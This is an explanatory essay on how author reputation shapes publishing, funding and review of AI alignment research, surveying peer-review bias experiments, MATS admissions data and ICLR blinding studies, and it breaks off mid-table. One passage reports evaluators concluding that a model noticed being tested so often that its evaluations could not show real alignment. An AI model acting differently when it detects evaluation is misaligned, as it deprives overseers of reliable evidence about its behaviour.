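# How Reputation-Weighted Gatekeeping Shapes Which Alignment Research Gets Done and Trusted

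## What is reputation-weighted gatekeeping, and where does alignment research meet it?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and society intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. The field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, has about 600 full-time workers, up from about 300 in 2022. Much of the early alignment work appeared on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Machine learning conferences and industry laboratories now produce far more of the research, but the organisers of ILIAD (2025), a conference series on alignment,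 argue that academic journals still offer no good venue for conceptual and mathematical work.

A gatekeeper is a person or body that decides whether to publish, promote, fund or display a piece of work. Alignment research faces gatekeepers wherever it appears. Gatekeeping is reputation-weighted when the decision depends partly on who the author is.

### Prestige bias, peer review and the Matthew effect

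Prestige bias means judging the same work differently because of its author's fame or institution. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), retells a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name had gone missing from a manuscript. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science turned the paper down as the work of a crank, then found merits in it when they learned who had written it. Merton admitted that almost nobody knew how often this happened, and that most of what people said about it was anecdote and gossip.

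Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by other researchers, usually before a journal or conference accepts it. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors don't know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither side knows the other's identity, although *Prestige over merit* (2025) notes that reviewers often recognise senior authors. It also distinguishes hierarchical bias, where reviewers as a group favour high-status authors, from homophilic bias, where reviewers favour people like themselves. The two are hard to tell apart in a field of a few hundred people, because a reviewer who goes easy on a famous colleague may be responding to the fame or to a shared outlook.

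Prestige bias concerns a single judgement. The Matthew effect is what can happen over many. Merton used the name, from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have, for the way recognised scientists collect more credit for a contribution than unknown scientists get for a comparable one. The evidence came mainly from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who described the pattern as its beneficiaries and so had little reason to invent it. (Merton later conceded that Zuckerman should have been a co-author, which is a fair example of the problem.)

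Merton's sequel, *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), quotes an example from two biologists, Richard Lewontin and John Hubby, who wrote a pair of papers together, published them back to back in one journal issue and took turns as senior author. Lewontin was much better known to the intended readers, and the paper with him as senior author drew about 525 citations, while the other drew about 310. The comparison is only suggestive, because one paper described a method and the other its results. Merton calls the broader process cumulative advantage, in which early opportunities and rewards bring further ones and the gap between researchers widens until something counteracts it.

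### Three things that "reputation" can mean

People use the word for at least three things, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

Reputation can rest on a track record, meaning the checkable results of a person's past work, such as experiments that others have repeated, code that runs, and proofs that hold. A gatekeeper who consults it is looking at evidence about the author's reliability, not at the new work itself.

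Another is an institution's name. A university or laboratory has usually selected its people with some care, so its name is informative about them as a group, but it is weak evidence about any one paper. People without such a credential can have their work dismissed or credited to someone else. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave a student, S. K. Roy, about 95 percent of the credit for a set of rice experiments. In a letter that Merton quotes, Haldane predicted that colleagues would see that Roy had no doctorate and conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it".

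Reputation can also mean personal acquaintance, where the gatekeeper has worked with the author or trusts somebody who has. This counts heavily in alignment. At the end of 2025 MATS, a research fellowship that trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. According to its summary, which reports impressions rather than counts, the dominant signal in hiring is direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. The summary attributes this to a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors, which makes organisations particularly anxious to avoid bad hires.

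MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* also reports that in the summer 2026 admissions round, mentors ranked 19.6 percent of the applicants who named a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 percent of the rest. Much of that gap may have nothing to do with deference. Applicants removed by early screening often never supplied references, which puts them in the second group, and applicants with such referees may have done more relevant work. Among the 791 applicants for empirical research who reached the last stage, having such a referee only weakly predicted being ranked. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, it would correctly identify the ranked one about 57 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

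MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that, in an earlier cohort, mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 to fellows with a referee at a safety organisation and 7.31 to the rest. Among 59 fellows, the referee's affiliation explained no variation in the ratings beyond what the scores from the centralised application review already explained. The sample is small and includes only people MATS admitted, so it cannot show how rejected applicants would have done. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that reviewers who read the applications carefully had already picked up whatever the referee's affiliation could add.

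### Why gatekeepers look at names at all

The most obvious reason for relying on reputation is that researchers don't have time to read everything. Merton cited surveys that found any one chemist read about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and a study that found the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' choices of what to read. The number of papers has grown since then. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, received more than 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time in March 2026, twice the 2020 level, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

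Quality is also hard to judge in this field, partly because researchers disagree about the goal. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that they often disagree about what they are trying to align, as well as which properties an aligned system should have. On one conception, a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users set. A reviewer who holds that view may see little point in a paper on the hidden goals of future AI agents, however careful the paper is. Distrust between communities makes this worse. ILIAD's organisers report that some academics consider alignment work sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers consider academia slow and obsessed with credentials. Under these conditions, readers easily fall back on an author's affiliation to judge quality, whether it counts for or against the work.

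Alignment claims can also be hard to test. Some concern systems that nobody has built yet, and others concern current systems that can recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by the testing organisation Apollo Research. They report that the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of actual alignment. When a good result could mean either that a model is safe or that it recognised the test, readers have more reason than usual to ask who ran the evaluation.

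Deference can still do harm. Merton pointed out that it can confirm itself, because readers who expect an eminent author's paper to matter read it with special care and therefore get more out of it. They skim an equally good paper by an unknown author and never discover their mistake.

Suppose, though, that the gatekeeper is right that papers from famous institutions are sounder on average. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of conference decisions, still classes acting on this belief as statistical discrimination, which means treating an individual according to the average of a group. The paper argues that double-blind review exists to prevent this, whether or not the belief is accurate. A funder or a busy reader may reasonably prefer the best guess that the available information allows. Part of the dispute over reputation is about whether gatekeepers should avoid judging papers by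 group averages or make the best guess they can.

### The gates, in the order a researcher meets them

1. Training programmes choose who gets a mentor and a first project, and MATS, which selects about 4 to 7 percent of its applicants, tells them that the strongest candidates have a relevant track record and "credible references".
2. Grantmakers, such as the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, decide who can afford to work on an independent project.
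3. Forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum display posts partly according to karma, the points that other users' votes confer.
4. Preprint servers control who may post, and since 21 January 2026 arXiv has required first-time submitters to find an established arXiv author in their own field to endorse them, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported.
5. Conferences and journals send a manuscript to reviewers, after which an editor or an area chair, the senior researcher in charge of a batch of conference papers, makes the decision.
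6. Readers choose what to study closely and build on, and the founders of the planned Alignment journal observe that informally published work often gets no deep expert review unless it is among the most popular.

### One finding, two authors

The following case is an illustration with invented people and an invented result. It is not evidence that any real gatekeeper behaves this way.

Suppose a manuscript reports that a popular method for training a language model to be honest works only on questions phrased like those in the training data. When the questions are rephrased, the model lies as often as it did before the training. The finding is correct, and the manuscript comes with working code. The same manuscript could come from an unknown independent researcher or from a well-known researcher at a large AI laboratory.

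| Gate | Unknown independent researcher | Well-known laboratory researcher | Where the name could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training programme | Applies with the finding as a work sample, has no referee in the field, and misses a place | Has no need to apply | Yes, through acquaintance |
| Grant | Asks for six months' salary; the funder knows nobody who can vouch for the applicant and declines | Draws a salary and computing time from the laboratory | Yes, through acquaintance and track record |
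| Forum | Posts a summary, collects four votes and drops out of view within a day | Posts the same summary; colleagues vote and comment within the hour | Yes, if readers open posts by author |
| Preprint server | Writes to strangers for an endorsement and waits three weeks | Has posted in the same section before and needs no endorsement | Yes, by written rule |
| Conference | Reviewers split, and the area chair rejects the paper | Reviewers split the same way; the area chair has seen the preprint and gives it the benefit of the doubt | Only if the blind leaks |
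| Readers' attention | Two citations after a year | Other laboratories rerun the experiment within a month | Yes, through all three kinds of reputation |

The preprint server is the only gate in the table with a formal rule about who the researcher is. At the other gates, people can weigh the researcher's name at their own discretion, which makes its influence harder to detect. The type of work matters too. If the finding had been a conceptual argument, a moderator might have classed it as a position paper. According to The Decoder, arXiv's computer science section relies on outside peer review to vet position papers. Ordinary research papers don't have to meet that requirement.

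Some of the differences in the table could be justified. The laboratory researcher may have earned the salary with earlier results, and readers who know that the laboratory checks its experiments internally have some reason to trust them. But both researchers in the story have the same manuscript, which favors the independent one. Without a mentor, a grant or much computing time, the independent researcher would probably submit a weaker paper. A reviewer who rejected it without any clue to who wrote it would be responding to a real difference in quality that earlier gatekeepers had helped to create.

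### The two errors

A gatekeeper can reject good work by unknown people or trust bad work by known ones. Merton made a similar distinction about the Nobel Prize. The committees seldom honour inferior work, but they pass over many scientists who deserve the prize as much as the winners do, largely because the number of prizes is fixed. Fellowships also have a limited number of places. MATS (2026) made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants in summer 2026, so if more than 120 applicants deserved a place, it would have turned good people away even with flawless judgement.

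If conferences and readers ignore the hypothetical finding above, developers can go on relying on an honesty method that fails. The same can happen if conferences and readers believe a flawed paper in favour of that method because a famous laboratory released it.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows how the errors trade off. Unknown authors submit 100 papers, of which 30 are sound, and well-known authors submit 100, of which 60 are sound. Reviews are favourable for 80 percent of sound papers and 30 percent of unsound ones. The gatekeeper accepts a paper if its chance of being sound is at least 60 percent.

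A gatekeeper who cannot see the names accepts all 105 favourably reviewed papers, because 72 of them (69 percent) are sound. A gatekeeper who sees the names and knows the true averages accepts only the favourably reviewed papers by known authors, of which 80 percent are sound (48 of 60), and rejects those by unknown authors, of which 53 percent are sound (24 of 45). This reduces the number of unsound papers accepted from 33 to 12, but it also excludes 24 sound papers, all by unknown authors.

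A second, independent review of those 45 papers would recover most of the sound ones, even if it were no more accurate than the first. It would favour about 19 sound papers and 6 unsound ones. About 75 percent of the papers it favoured would therefore be sound, which meets the threshold, but someone would have to find time for 45 more reviews.

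## Do reviewers judge the same paper differently when they know who wrote it?

The last example assumed a rule for the gatekeeper to follow. Researchers have tested how real reviewers respond to a name by showing some reviewers who wrote a paper and hiding it from others. Several experiments found that a well-known name helps, but results range from roughly triple the odds of a favourable verdict to no measurable effect. None of these experiments used alignment papers.

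### A laureate and a novice with the same manuscript

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a single finance manuscript co-written by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar, while Inoua, an early-career research associate, had 42. They worked at the same institute at Chapman University, so a difference in affiliation could not explain the results. Smith and Inoua had not posted or presented the manuscript anywhere, so reviewers couldn't identify them by searching for the title.

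The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers, randomly assigned to five groups, to review the paper. One group saw only Smith's name in the invitation and on the manuscript, another saw only Inoua's in both places, and a third saw no name at all. The other two groups got an anonymous invitation, followed by a manuscript that named only Smith for one group and only Inoua for the other.

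People who agree to review a laureate's paper may differ from people who agree to review an unknown author's. The main comparison therefore uses only the three groups whose invitations didn't name an author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (laureate) | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| No name | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
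| Inoua (novice) | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

A recommendation to reject matters a great deal at this journal, because it eventually published 93 percent of the manuscripts it invited authors to revise after the first round.

The anonymous version makes it possible to tell how much of the 43-percentage-point gap in rejection rates between the two named versions came from reviewers favoring Smith and how much came from them penalizing Inoua. Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 points, and Inoua's raised it by about 17. This baseline isn't perfectly neutral, since a reviewer can still imagine an author. Smith's name also raised the ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate.

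Fame also made it easier to find reviewers. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5 percent agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 percent when it named nobody and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant.

The evidence that reviewers penalize unknown authors is weaker than the evidence that they favor famous ones. When the invitation named Inoua, 51.8 percent of reviewers recommended rejection, which is not significantly different from the 48.2 percent who did so when the paper was anonymous. Reviewers who agreed to review a paper knowing that its author was obscure were apparently more lenient. An obscure author might therefore face little penalty at the reviewing stage if the journal names authors in its invitations, although the experiment was too small to detect a modest one. Smith's advantage did not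 shrink in the same way, as only 18.7 percent of reviewers recommended rejection when the invitation named Smith.

The study used one paper in one field, and the gap in status between Smith and Inoua was about as large as anyone could arrange. The reviewers also knew that their reports would be used in a study of peer review, but not what the study was testing. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that racial discrimination may have contributed, since Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned. They think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which reviewers extended their good opinion of Smith's earlier work to the new manuscript, but they could not test this.

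### Five hundred conference papers

An experiment on many papers depends less on the quirks of any one paper. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) studied 500 submissions to a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Two of the three researchers were chairing the conference's programme and had to consider whether to start hiding authors' names from reviewers. They split the reviewers at random into two pools of 121. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not, although a few reviews never arrived.

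They used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then tested whether, among papers of equal measured quality, reviewers who saw names were more favourable to famous authors, top universities and top companies. Famous authors had at least three earlier papers at the conference and at least 100 publications overall. The top universities were the 50 highest-ranked in computer science, and the top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook.

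The results are odds ratios, which give the number by which a feature of a paper multiplies its odds of a favourable review. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a paper with a 25 percent chance of a favourable review has odds of 1 to 3. The ratio for a famous author was 1.63, which turns odds of 1 to 3 into 1.63 to 3, or a chance of about 35 percent.

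| Feature of the paper | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | A 25% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 | 35% |
| Author at a top university | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 | 34% |
| Author at a top company | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 | 41% |

An odds ratio of 2.10 does not mean that the chance doubles. The confidence intervals are also wide, and the one for famous authors barely excludes the possibility of no effect.

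The underlying model is a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × quality + *c* × fame,

where *p* is the probability of a favourable review from someone who sees the names, and fame is 1 for a paper with a famous author and 0 otherwise. The estimate of *c* was 0.49, and raising the constant *e* to that power gives the odds ratio of 1.63. The estimate of *b* was 0.80 for each standard deviation of measured quality. A famous author was therefore worth about as much as 0.6 standard deviations of quality, and a top company about 0.9. The company result is probably the most relevant to alignment, where industrial laboratories produce so much of the research.

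Reviewers who saw author names did not give higher scores on average, but the names seem to have changed which papers they favoured.

Names also affected which papers people wanted to review. Conference reviewers usually bid for papers before the organisers assign them. Reviewers who saw names bid for fewer papers (19.9 on average, against 24.9 for those who did not), and their bids leaned slightly towards papers from top universities (an odds ratio of 1.13) and top companies (1.17). *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* (Tomkins and Heavlin, 2017) suggests that hiding names made reviewers more engaged. Names may also simply have helped reviewers rule papers out quickly.

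The most serious criticism is that blinded reviewers' scores are a noisy measure of quality. Two blinded reviewers of the same paper agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.38. If papers from top universities really are better on average, the scores capture only part of that advantage. Reviewers who see names may notice more of it just by reading the papers, and the difference can then appear in the regression as an effect of the university's name, even if there is no bias.

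Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, simulated this problem and found that, under plausible conditions, a test designed to give false alarms 5 percent of the time could give them at least half the time. They also warned that, because one pool saw names while bidding, the pools may have ended up with different kinds of reviewer for the same paper. They did not claim that the bias was absent.

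The experiment may have missed part of a real effect because even the reviewers who could see names in the conference software read manuscripts without them. It also ended before reviewers discussed the papers and the chairs made final decisions. The results support the view that names influenced reviewers, but I would not rely heavily on the exact odds ratios.

### Trials on journal and conference submissions

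*The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports a trial at the *American Economic Review* in which hiding authors' names made referees more critical and lowered acceptance rates. Acceptance rates fell for authors at near-top universities and outside academia, but authors at top-ranked universities, low-ranked universities and colleges were hardly affected.

*Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing* (Snodgrass, 2006) describes a trial of 1,498 papers in which a journal assigned every other paper to double-blind review for two years. Acceptance rates in some groups fell by more than 7 percentage points under double-blind review. Snodgrass places these groups in the grey area where editors most need to use judgement, which suggests that names matter most for borderline papers. A simple preference for prestige would instead have helped the top universities most.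 The blinding was fairly light. An assistant removed the name from the title page and usually scanned the first page for other clues, so a referee could still have recognised an author from the rest of the text.

The journal's board then adopted double-blind review. Laband's *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?* quotes Orley Ashenfelter's explanation that the board acted because hiding names changed which papers the journal published, even though findings on the nature of any bias were ambiguous. The American Economic Association announced in 2011 that it would drop the policy, partly because anonymity had become hard to maintain.

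A more recent trial at the journal *Functional Ecology* looked at authors' countries rather than their fame. The journal received 3,739 submissions between 2019 and 2022 and sent 1,432 of them to reviewers, according to *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial* (2023). All authors submitted anonymous manuscripts, and the journal added a title page with the authors' details to a random half.

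Fox (2023) reports in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* that authors in wealthier countries received higher scores and more invitations to revise when reviewers knew who they were. Authors in poorer countries did about equally well either way. Like the better-supported half of the Nobel result, this is a bonus for one group without a clear penalty for the other. Fox suspects that an author's country affects reviewers in the same way as institutional prestige, but the trial did not test the cause.

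Potential reviewers were also more willing to review anonymous papers. This is more consistent with the bidding at the web search conference than with reviewers' eagerness to review Smith's paper. A laureate's name may attract reviewers in a way that ordinary names do not.

About 60 percent of the blinded reviewers said they knew or suspected who the anonymous authors were, and 90 percent of those guesses were at least partly right. Roughly half of the blinded reviewers therefore had some idea who wrote the paper, so the trial probably understates the effect of complete anonymity.

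Editors could still see the names. Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024), in *Editors are biased too*, reanalysed the data, adjusting for reviewer bias and paper quality. They found that editors were more likely to invite revisions of high-scoring manuscripts when the first author was a man from a very highly developed country. Hiding names from reviewers does little about this preference among editors.

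Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, compared single-blind and double-blind review by using both simultaneously on 530 submissions to an academic conference. Each paper received at least three reviews of each kind. The team randomly assigned the reviewers, who numbered more than 100, according to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025). The two systems agreed on only 40 percent of the top-rated submissions.

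Two panels working under identical rules would also have disagreed, so the other 60 percent can't all be attributed to names. Pleskac told INFORMS that variation between individual reviewers was by far the strongest effect. Tomkins and colleagues cite an experiment at NIPS, a machine learning conference, which implied that a second committee would accept only 38 to 64 percent of the papers the first had accepted.

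Names still had some influence. Single-blind reviewers favoured papers with senior co-authors and disfavoured Asian first authors relative to white ones. They also favoured first authors who were PhD students or research scientists, which a simple preference for status does not easily explain. Male first authors scored slightly higher under both systems, and the gap was larger when reviewers couldn't see names. With so much noise and so many author traits to compare, the individual differences need replication in other fields.

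### Manuscripts planted to test reviewers

The most famous study of prestige in peer review is one of the hardest to interpret. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted the articles to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors and reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for "serious methodological flaws", as Snodgrass recounts.

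The study had no control group. Nobody resubmitted the same articles under their original names, so the rejections could reflect the unreliability of peer review rather than prestige. If a journal accepted one paper in five by lottery, it would reject at least eight of nine resubmissions about 44 percent of the time. Peters and Ceci took the reviewers' near-perfect agreement as support for bias, but reviewers who recommend rejecting most papers will often agree anyway.

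Huber and colleagues also object that the new versions changed the author and the institution together, and replaced real universities with made-up non-academic organisations. They add that the articles were older by then, so their findings might no longer have been new. The study is best treated as the prompt for better experiments that followed.

Kanu Okike and colleagues tested this in 2016. They wrote a fake manuscript about communication and safety during surgery and attributed it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) reports that 62 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal saw the names and 57 did not. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87 percent of the reviewers who saw the names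 recommended acceptance, compared with 68 percent of those who did not.

The team had planted five subtle errors in the manuscript, and reviewers in both groups found fewer than one on average. Famous names did not make reviewers miss more errors, but the average was so low that it could not have fallen much.

This experiment had no version with an obscure author, so part of the 19-point gap could come from anonymity itself, if reviewers are more suspicious of a paper with no name on it. That is a reasonable worry, because hiding names lowered the average rating in both the economics and ecology trials. Huber and colleagues designed their third version to address this problem. Reviewers were harsher when they saw Inoua's name than when they saw no name, so seeing a name can't by itself explain why they treated Smith more favourably.

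### Experiments that found little or nothing

Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, ran a much larger experiment and found a much smaller effect. They asked 4,147 scientists in astronomy, cardiology, materials science, political science, psychology and public health to rate an abstract from their own discipline. The text stayed the same, but the author's affiliation varied between a high-status American university, a lower-status American university and a lower-status university elsewhere.

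Participants rated the abstract's originality, credibility, significance and clarity. Across all six disciplines, the estimated effect of affiliation was close to zero. The 99 percent confidence intervals ruled out differences of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction, which is stronger evidence than a nonsignificant result alone.

The participants also said whether they would open the full paper and whether they would include it in a selective conference. Of 36 comparisons within disciplines, two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. In one of the two, political scientists were less likely to choose the abstract when it came from the higher-status American university, contrary to the prestige hypothesis.

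The findings were similar among participants who correctly answered a question about what they had been shown, so inattention is an unlikely explanation for the result. The result still calls for caution because nothing depended on participants' answers. They also read only an abstract, and because they were required to read it, the experiment could not detect scientists who see an unfamiliar university and never open the paper.

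In a 1978 experiment by Mahoney and colleagues, described by Snodgrass, 68 volunteer reviewers for two psychology journals did not respond significantly to whether a manuscript came from a prestigious university or an obscure college. With so few reviewers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A 1994 study of the *Journal of Pediatrics* found no significant relationship between institutional rank and recommendations for 258 full-length papers, but it did find one for 147 brief reports. That study was observational, so better work from higher-ranked institutions could explain the relationship for brief reports.

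A trial from the same year found almost the reverse of prestige bias. Fisher and colleagues randomly assigned 57 manuscripts to blinded or unblinded review, and only the blinded reviewers gave better scores to authors with more publications. Fisher's team thought that the blinded reviewers had recognised better work, while those who saw the names let other considerations interfere. Fifty-seven manuscripts are too few to settle that, but the result suggests that hiding names does not necessarily hurt established authors.

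### Why the results differ so much

Odds ratios make the spread in some of the results easier to see. The first two below are converted from the percentages already given, and the one for Blank comes from Tomkins and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies. The ratios are only roughly comparable because the experiments defined a favourable verdict differently.

| Experiment | Status difference | Odds ratio for a favourable verdict |
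|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Nobel laureate, compared with no name | 3.2 |
| Okike and colleagues | Two past presidents of a surgeons' academy, compared with no names | 3.1 |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Famous author, compared with other authors | 1.6 |
| Blank | Top-50 institution | 1.0 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Status of the author's university or country | 0.9 to 1.05 |

The size of the status difference is probably part of the explanation. The largest effects come from people almost everyone in the field would recognise, and the smallest from institutions. A reviewer learns less about an author from a university's name than from a laureate's. Most authors are neither laureates nor complete unknowns, so the 43-point gap between Smith and Inoua is a poor estimate of what a typical researcher gains or loses.

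The Nobel experiment used a single manuscript, which separates the effect of the name from differences in quality between papers but ties the result to that text. Without a name, reviewers were almost evenly divided between rejecting Smith and Inoua's manuscript and letting it continue, which left a lot of room for a name to sway them. An odds ratio of 1.63 raises a 50 percent chance to 62 percent, but a 5 percent chance only to about 8 percent. An experiment on hundreds of submissions includes many that reviewers would reject whoever wrote them.

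The effect may also be stronger when reviews have real consequences. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (2006) describes how the American Heart Association showed reviewers the authors' names and institutions on conference abstracts in 2000 and 2001 and then hid them. Nielsen and colleagues report that, across some 13,000 abstracts, showing these details gave a relative advantage to American authors and to prestigious American institutions. These reviewers, like Nielsen's participants, were judging abstracts, but their scores affected who got to present. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the association changed its policy between years instead of assigning abstracts at random, and other things may also have changed.

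Time pressure seems a less promising explanation. Huber and colleagues suggest that conference reviewers, who review a batch of papers by one deadline, might rely on authors' names more than journal reviewers do. Yet the two largest effects in the table come from journals. Differences in status and design are big enough to hide any effect of time pressure, so this is weak evidence either way.

### Which reviewers were right?

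If reviewers judge the same manuscript differently under different names, the names have influenced them, but the difference does not show which verdict was correct. The reviewers who saw Smith's name may have overlooked flaws, or those who saw no name may have been too quick to dismiss a sound paper. The experiment had no independent measure of the manuscript's quality, and averaging the three groups' verdicts would not provide one.

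Okike's manuscript came closer to having a known correct recommendation, because the team had deliberately put errors in it. If those errors were serious enough to justify rejection, the blinded reviewers did better, although most of them still recommended acceptance. But Okike told Retraction Watch that the team had made the errors subtle so that they would not spoil the overall impression of quality. If the paper deserved acceptance despite the errors, the reviewers who saw the famous names did better.

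Pleskac and colleagues tried to check reviewers' scores against later outcomes. Single-blind and double-blind scores predicted eventual publication about equally well, and neither predicted the quality of the talks. This is some evidence that the names added little useful information. However, the team could judge talks only for submissions the conference accepted, and other gatekeepers, some of whom may have known who wrote the papers, decided which ones were published.

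Huber and colleagues conclude that double-blind review is a minimum requirement for an unbiased process. That follows if the aim is to remove prestige bias. But whether double-blind review helps reviewers judge which papers are sound also depends on how well an author's reputation predicts sound work, which their experiment did not measure.

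## Has hiding names removed prestige bias at machine learning conferences?

Much empirical alignment research goes through large machine learning conferences, which now routinely hide authors' names from reviewers. This has probably reduced prestige bias without removing it. The remaining bias is small and seems to arise mostly when a senior researcher has to decide on a paper with mixed reviews and easily identifiable authors.

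### How a large conference decides

The best evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), because it publishes reviews and authors' names for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions, about 18,000 reviewers and 5,355 accepted papers for its latest completed round.

At ICLR, at least three reviewers score each paper without seeing who wrote it. The authors reply and can revise the paper, and the reviewers discuss it and may change their scores. An area chair then recommends a decision. Senior area chairs, who each oversee about 15 area chairs, check that they apply similar standards and help with borderline papers. The programme chairs, who run the whole process, join in on the hardest cases. ICLR also hides authors' names from area chairs, according to its guide for senior area chairs.

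Area chairs do more than average the scores. ICLR expects them to weigh the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and their own assessment. The organisers of NeurIPS, another large conference (formerly called NIPS), told area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* that their judgement "largely determines our program".

### What changed when ICLR hid names

ICLR reviewers could see authors' names until the conference switched to double-blind review for 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, analysed 5,027 submissions from 2017 to 2020. They split each year's papers into thirds by how often other researchers had cited the authors' earlier work.

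Papers by the most-cited authors scored significantly lower in 2018 than in 2017, while scores in the other two thirds did not change significantly. No group's scores changed significantly between 2018 and 2019, when both years used double-blind review. As in the Nobel experiment, hiding names seems to have removed a bonus for famous authors without helping unknown authors much.

The lower scores did not lead to significantly fewer acceptances. Sun and colleagues think many of the affected papers were good enough to get in anyway. However, their count of accepted papers included those that ICLR had only invited to a workshop, which brought the acceptance rate to about half. The result might have been different at a stricter cutoff.

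Reviewers also disagreed more after the switch, at least about papers in the top and middle thirds. Some of their earlier agreement may have come from recognizing the same well-known names, in which case lower reliability doesn't necessarily mean worse reviewing. Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 collected fewer citations in two years than those it rejected in 2017, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that blinded reviewers were better at spotting weak papers. But novel work often collects citations slowly, so they suggest the drop could also mean that blinded reviewers were harsher on risky ideas they might once have accepted from a famous author.

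All of this evidence comes from comparing different years. ICLR did not assign papers to the two systems at random, and the mix of authors, papers or reviewers may have changed along with the policy. Authors did change when they posted their work. The share of papers that first appeared online after ICLR's decisions rose from 12 percent in 2017 to 55 percent in 2018.

The main result is also fragile, because a significant fall in one group and no significant change in the others does not establish that the first group fell by more. Sun and colleagues tested for that difference with a linear regression. In 2017, papers by the least-cited authors scored about 0.92 points lower on a ten-point scale than papers by the most-cited. Under double-blind review the gap was about 0.82 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. A linear regression can miss an effect confined to the most famous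 authors, so the team also compared thirds. But most of the link between prestige and scores evidently remained after the switch, either because well-cited authors write better papers or because reviewers still recognised them.

A change to the scoring form may have mattered more. In 2020 ICLR replaced its ten-point scale with four possible scores. Before the change, the acceptance rate fell by about 3 percentage points for each ten-percentile drop in prestige. Afterwards it fell by about 1.8. Reviewers may find it harder to express a slight preference for a known author on a coarse scale. This too compares two years, so it is more a reason to run an experiment than to redesign the form.

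### The decision on borderline papers

*Bias at the Borderline*, released in July 2026, examines what happens after reviewers score a paper. Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi collected 31,711 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025, all from double-blind years. They put each year's scores on a common scale and estimated the average score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance. They classified the 10,416 papers within half a standard deviation of that score as borderline. Chances of acceptance within this group ranged from about 12 percent at the bottom to 86 percent at the top.

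The researchers then compared papers with at least one author at a top-25 computer science institution to papers with none. They could do this only for 2021 onwards, because earlier records lacked the necessary affiliations. They counted industry laboratories as outside the top 25, so a paper written entirely at Anthropic or OpenAI would fall in the less prestigious group. The study therefore can't show whether a famous laboratory's name helps an alignment paper, and if it does, the measured gap between the two groups is probably too small.

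The team split the papers into a discovery half and a confirmatory half to see whether the same pattern appeared in both. The confirmatory half was not entirely fresh data, because the team had developed its software with access to all the papers and an author could have work in both halves.

| Papers with no top-25 author, compared with the rest | Discovery half | Confirmatory half |
|---|---|---|
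| Average reviewer score | 0.021 standard deviations lower | 0.017 standard deviations lower |
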